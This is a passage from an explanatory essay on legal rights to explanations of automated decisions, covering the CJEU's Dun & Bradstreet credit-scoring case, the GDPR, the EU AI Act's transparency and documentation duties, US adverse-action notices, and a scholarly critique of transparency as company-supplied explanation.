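The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A company that sells credit scores can therefore owe an explanation to the people it scores, even if it never deals with them.

The judges didn't say what counts as "strongly." A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60 after a clerk has looked at their savings might not be. A company that described its software as an aid to physicians who make their own decisions, as UnitedHealth describes nH Predict, would argue that the right doesn't apply at all. This is probably the biggest loophole in the GDPR right, since a company can add a final human review to almost any process.

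### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic to her. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The judges found that CK couldn't understand her score from the firm's statement that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

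Their decision was final, but the firm told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the firm had already done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given CK on each factor
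- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. She had good reason to check it, because the score the firm had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

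The Vienna court asked how much of this the GDPR required. In February 2025 the CJEU answered that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm also can't refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex.

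The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. The lender with the short scoring formula, for example, could tell its applicant that it would have accepted her with one fewer missed payment or with two years in her job. Giving her the formula itself would probably also be enough, since it is short and the judges objected to formulas that people can't follow.

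This kind of explanation is useful to an applicant who trusts the firm, but CK had received a score that contradicted the refusal. The expert's list was meant for someone in her position. The CJEU partly addressed this concern by noting that she has a separate right to see the data held about her, including the credit profile the firm generated. If the real profile differed from the one she received, the firm must explain how it produced the real one, though she still can't rerun the calculation without the formula.

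The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. By contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence even though no one outside the company had weighed its secret against his need to see it.

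The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, says that the national court decides the dispute, although the ruling also binds other national courts that face the same question. The Vienna court therefore still had to decide what CK would get more than five years after she had won in 2019, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

In October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR. It would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law firm's example is someone who sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that duties to inform people would be lighter in certain low-risk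 situations. The changes are not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position.

### Article 86, and a stricter French rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation even when the software didn't decide alone, so it could help someone whose case a clerk decided using a score from the software. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have a significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already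 provide it.

Article 86 may not be usable yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't appear to apply to it. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A company that received a request before December 2027 would probably reply that it has no high-risk system yet.

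France had already gone further for decisions by public bodies. Under a 2016 law, a citizen can ask how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about her, what data it processed, where the data came from, and what operations it performed. She can also ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to them in her case. The law makes exceptions for matters such as national security. Loomis wanted much the same information about COMPAS. The French rule works well for a weighted sum, but for a model with billions of weights it would produce a list that no citizen could use.

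### American notices for refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender whose licensed software returned only "refuse" would therefore have to get reasons from the vendor or work them out itself.

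According to official guidance on the regulation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can name a factor, such as "length of employment", without saying how or why it counted against her. The applicant with two missed payments and a new job would learn that both facts mattered, but not that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. The lender reveals no weights, so the rule poses little threat to trade secrets. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the score and the key factors that lowered it.

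Regulation B has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the regulation, warned lenders not to use models so complex that the lenders couldn't give accurate reasons for their decisions. In practice, a lender with such a model can use a method like SHAP to estimate how much each factor contributed and report the largest contributors, so the reliability of the notice depends on the method.

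Federal law requires no comparable notice for sentencing scores or teacher ratings, so Loomis and the Houston teachers had to rely on the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments but not private companies.

### Customers who license the system

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that customers, such as banks, employers and public agencies, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, the human oversight it needs and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Customers aren't entitled to the weights or the code, so the maker can usually comply without revealing a trade secret.

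They also have to wait. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though special provisions apply to systems meant for public authorities. If a vendor starts selling a closed credit-scoring program in November 2027 and then fixes only small bugs, a bank that uses it for years might never get a right to the instructions. The bank would be wise to ask for them in the contract.

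Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, already have a right under Article 53 of the EU AI Act to documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. Developers have had to provide it since August 2025. The Act's list of required contents includes the architecture and the number of parameters, which several large vendors don't publish. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, and someone who only chats with the finished product isn't entitled to any of this documentation.

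### Regulators

Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. If the Commission can't tell from the documents whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in by agreement, but a developer can't lawfully refuse the Commission.

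The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 notes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving false information can also lead to a fine.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but strengthened the AI Office. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office now has sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can compel companies to produce information, inspect them, and impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day.

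National authorities supervise most other systems. They can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and training data, but they can obtain its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Their powers date from 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authority. Even then, authorities will have little to enforce against credit-scoring software until the high-risk rules apply.

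Officials have to keep what they learn confidential, so the people affected by a system may never hear what they found.

### What the public can see

Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary can name large datasets and the main kinds of source without listing every document, so developers can still protect their methods.

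California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data.

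New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Lawmakers in Illinois have pursued a stronger measure, regular audits by an outside firm. An auditor can test whether a company follows its framework, which the public can't do just by reading it.

These state rules concern a company's precautions, so a Californian can't learn from a safety framework why a chatbot gave her a certain answer.

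### Secret formulas and unreadable networks

Most of these rules are more useful when a system is kept secret than when it is a network that people can't read. The table compares what each rule would reveal about a short secret formula and a large neural network.

| Right | Short secret formula | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | An exact account of how each fact counted | Which changes would alter the result, perhaps not why |
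| US reasons for refusing credit | Reasons read directly from the formula | Reasons estimated by a separate method |
| Article 13 instructions | Accuracy and limits, perhaps not the formula | Accuracy and limits |
| Regulator's access to the system | The complete rule | Better tests and partial decoding |

CK's case belongs in the middle column. The expert asked for a formula and for CK's value on each factor, which suggests that the firm could easily have explained the score if it had wanted to. The ruling is much harder to apply to a large neural network, because the firm must describe the procedure it "actually applied" and nobody may know that procedure in terms a person could follow. If judges took those words literally, a lender using such a model would be breaking the law even if it were willing to explain its decisions. The ruling could then push lenders towards readable models, which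 are often about as accurate for this kind of data.

If judges instead accept an account of what would have changed the result, a lender can comply by resubmitting the application to the model with different facts. The lender doesn't need to understand the model, but it does need to choose which changes to try. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, and a lender that tried only single changes could miss a pair that reversed the decision. A language model may also give different answers to the same application. If it refuses 60% of the time with two missed payments and 20% of the time with one, the lender can truthfully say only that an applicant with two would probably have been accepted with one.

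### Has transparency shrunk to explanation?

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that the law has been requiring the wrong kind of transparency. Transparency used to mean letting outsiders see the records for themselves, as under the EU's rules on access to documents. In AI law, they write, it has come to mean an account supplied by the company, which decides what to reveal and has a lot to lose from revealing anything damaging. If nobody outside the company checks that account, the company can keep the system secret and still call itself transparent.

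According to one analysis of the draft AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021, a vendor could meet all of Article 13's requirements for instructions without revealing the system's inner workings, by supplying guidance on use and some statistics about the outputs. The analysis also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background as suspect. Officials told victims who challenged it that they couldn't access its inputs.

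Busuioc and colleagues quote an objection from Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that it can help tax cheats. Busuioc's group answers that lay people don't have to read the material, because journalists, researchers and regulators can read it and report problems. They add that cheating works mainly against badly designed systems, such as one that treats water use as a sign of benefits fraud. That answer is less convincing for fraud detection, where cheating is a more serious risk than in lending.

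A better reply is that the external check they found missing now partly exists. The final Act gave individuals a right to an explanation, which the draft lacked. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a firm that invokes a trade secret has to show the material to an authority or a court, so it no longer makes the final decision on what stays hidden. An explanation can also help people who couldn't make use of disclosure. CK could have used a sentence about what would have got her the contract, but not the raw weights of a neural network.

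Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure isn't enough by itself, but their criticism still applies to Article 13 and to the published summaries, where the company writes the account and the reader can't check it. It also applies to errors that appear only across many cases. An authority that examines a formula because of one complaint may establish that the firm treated that person correctly, whereas a journalist with the formula could run thousands of cases through it and discover that it flags one group far more often than another.
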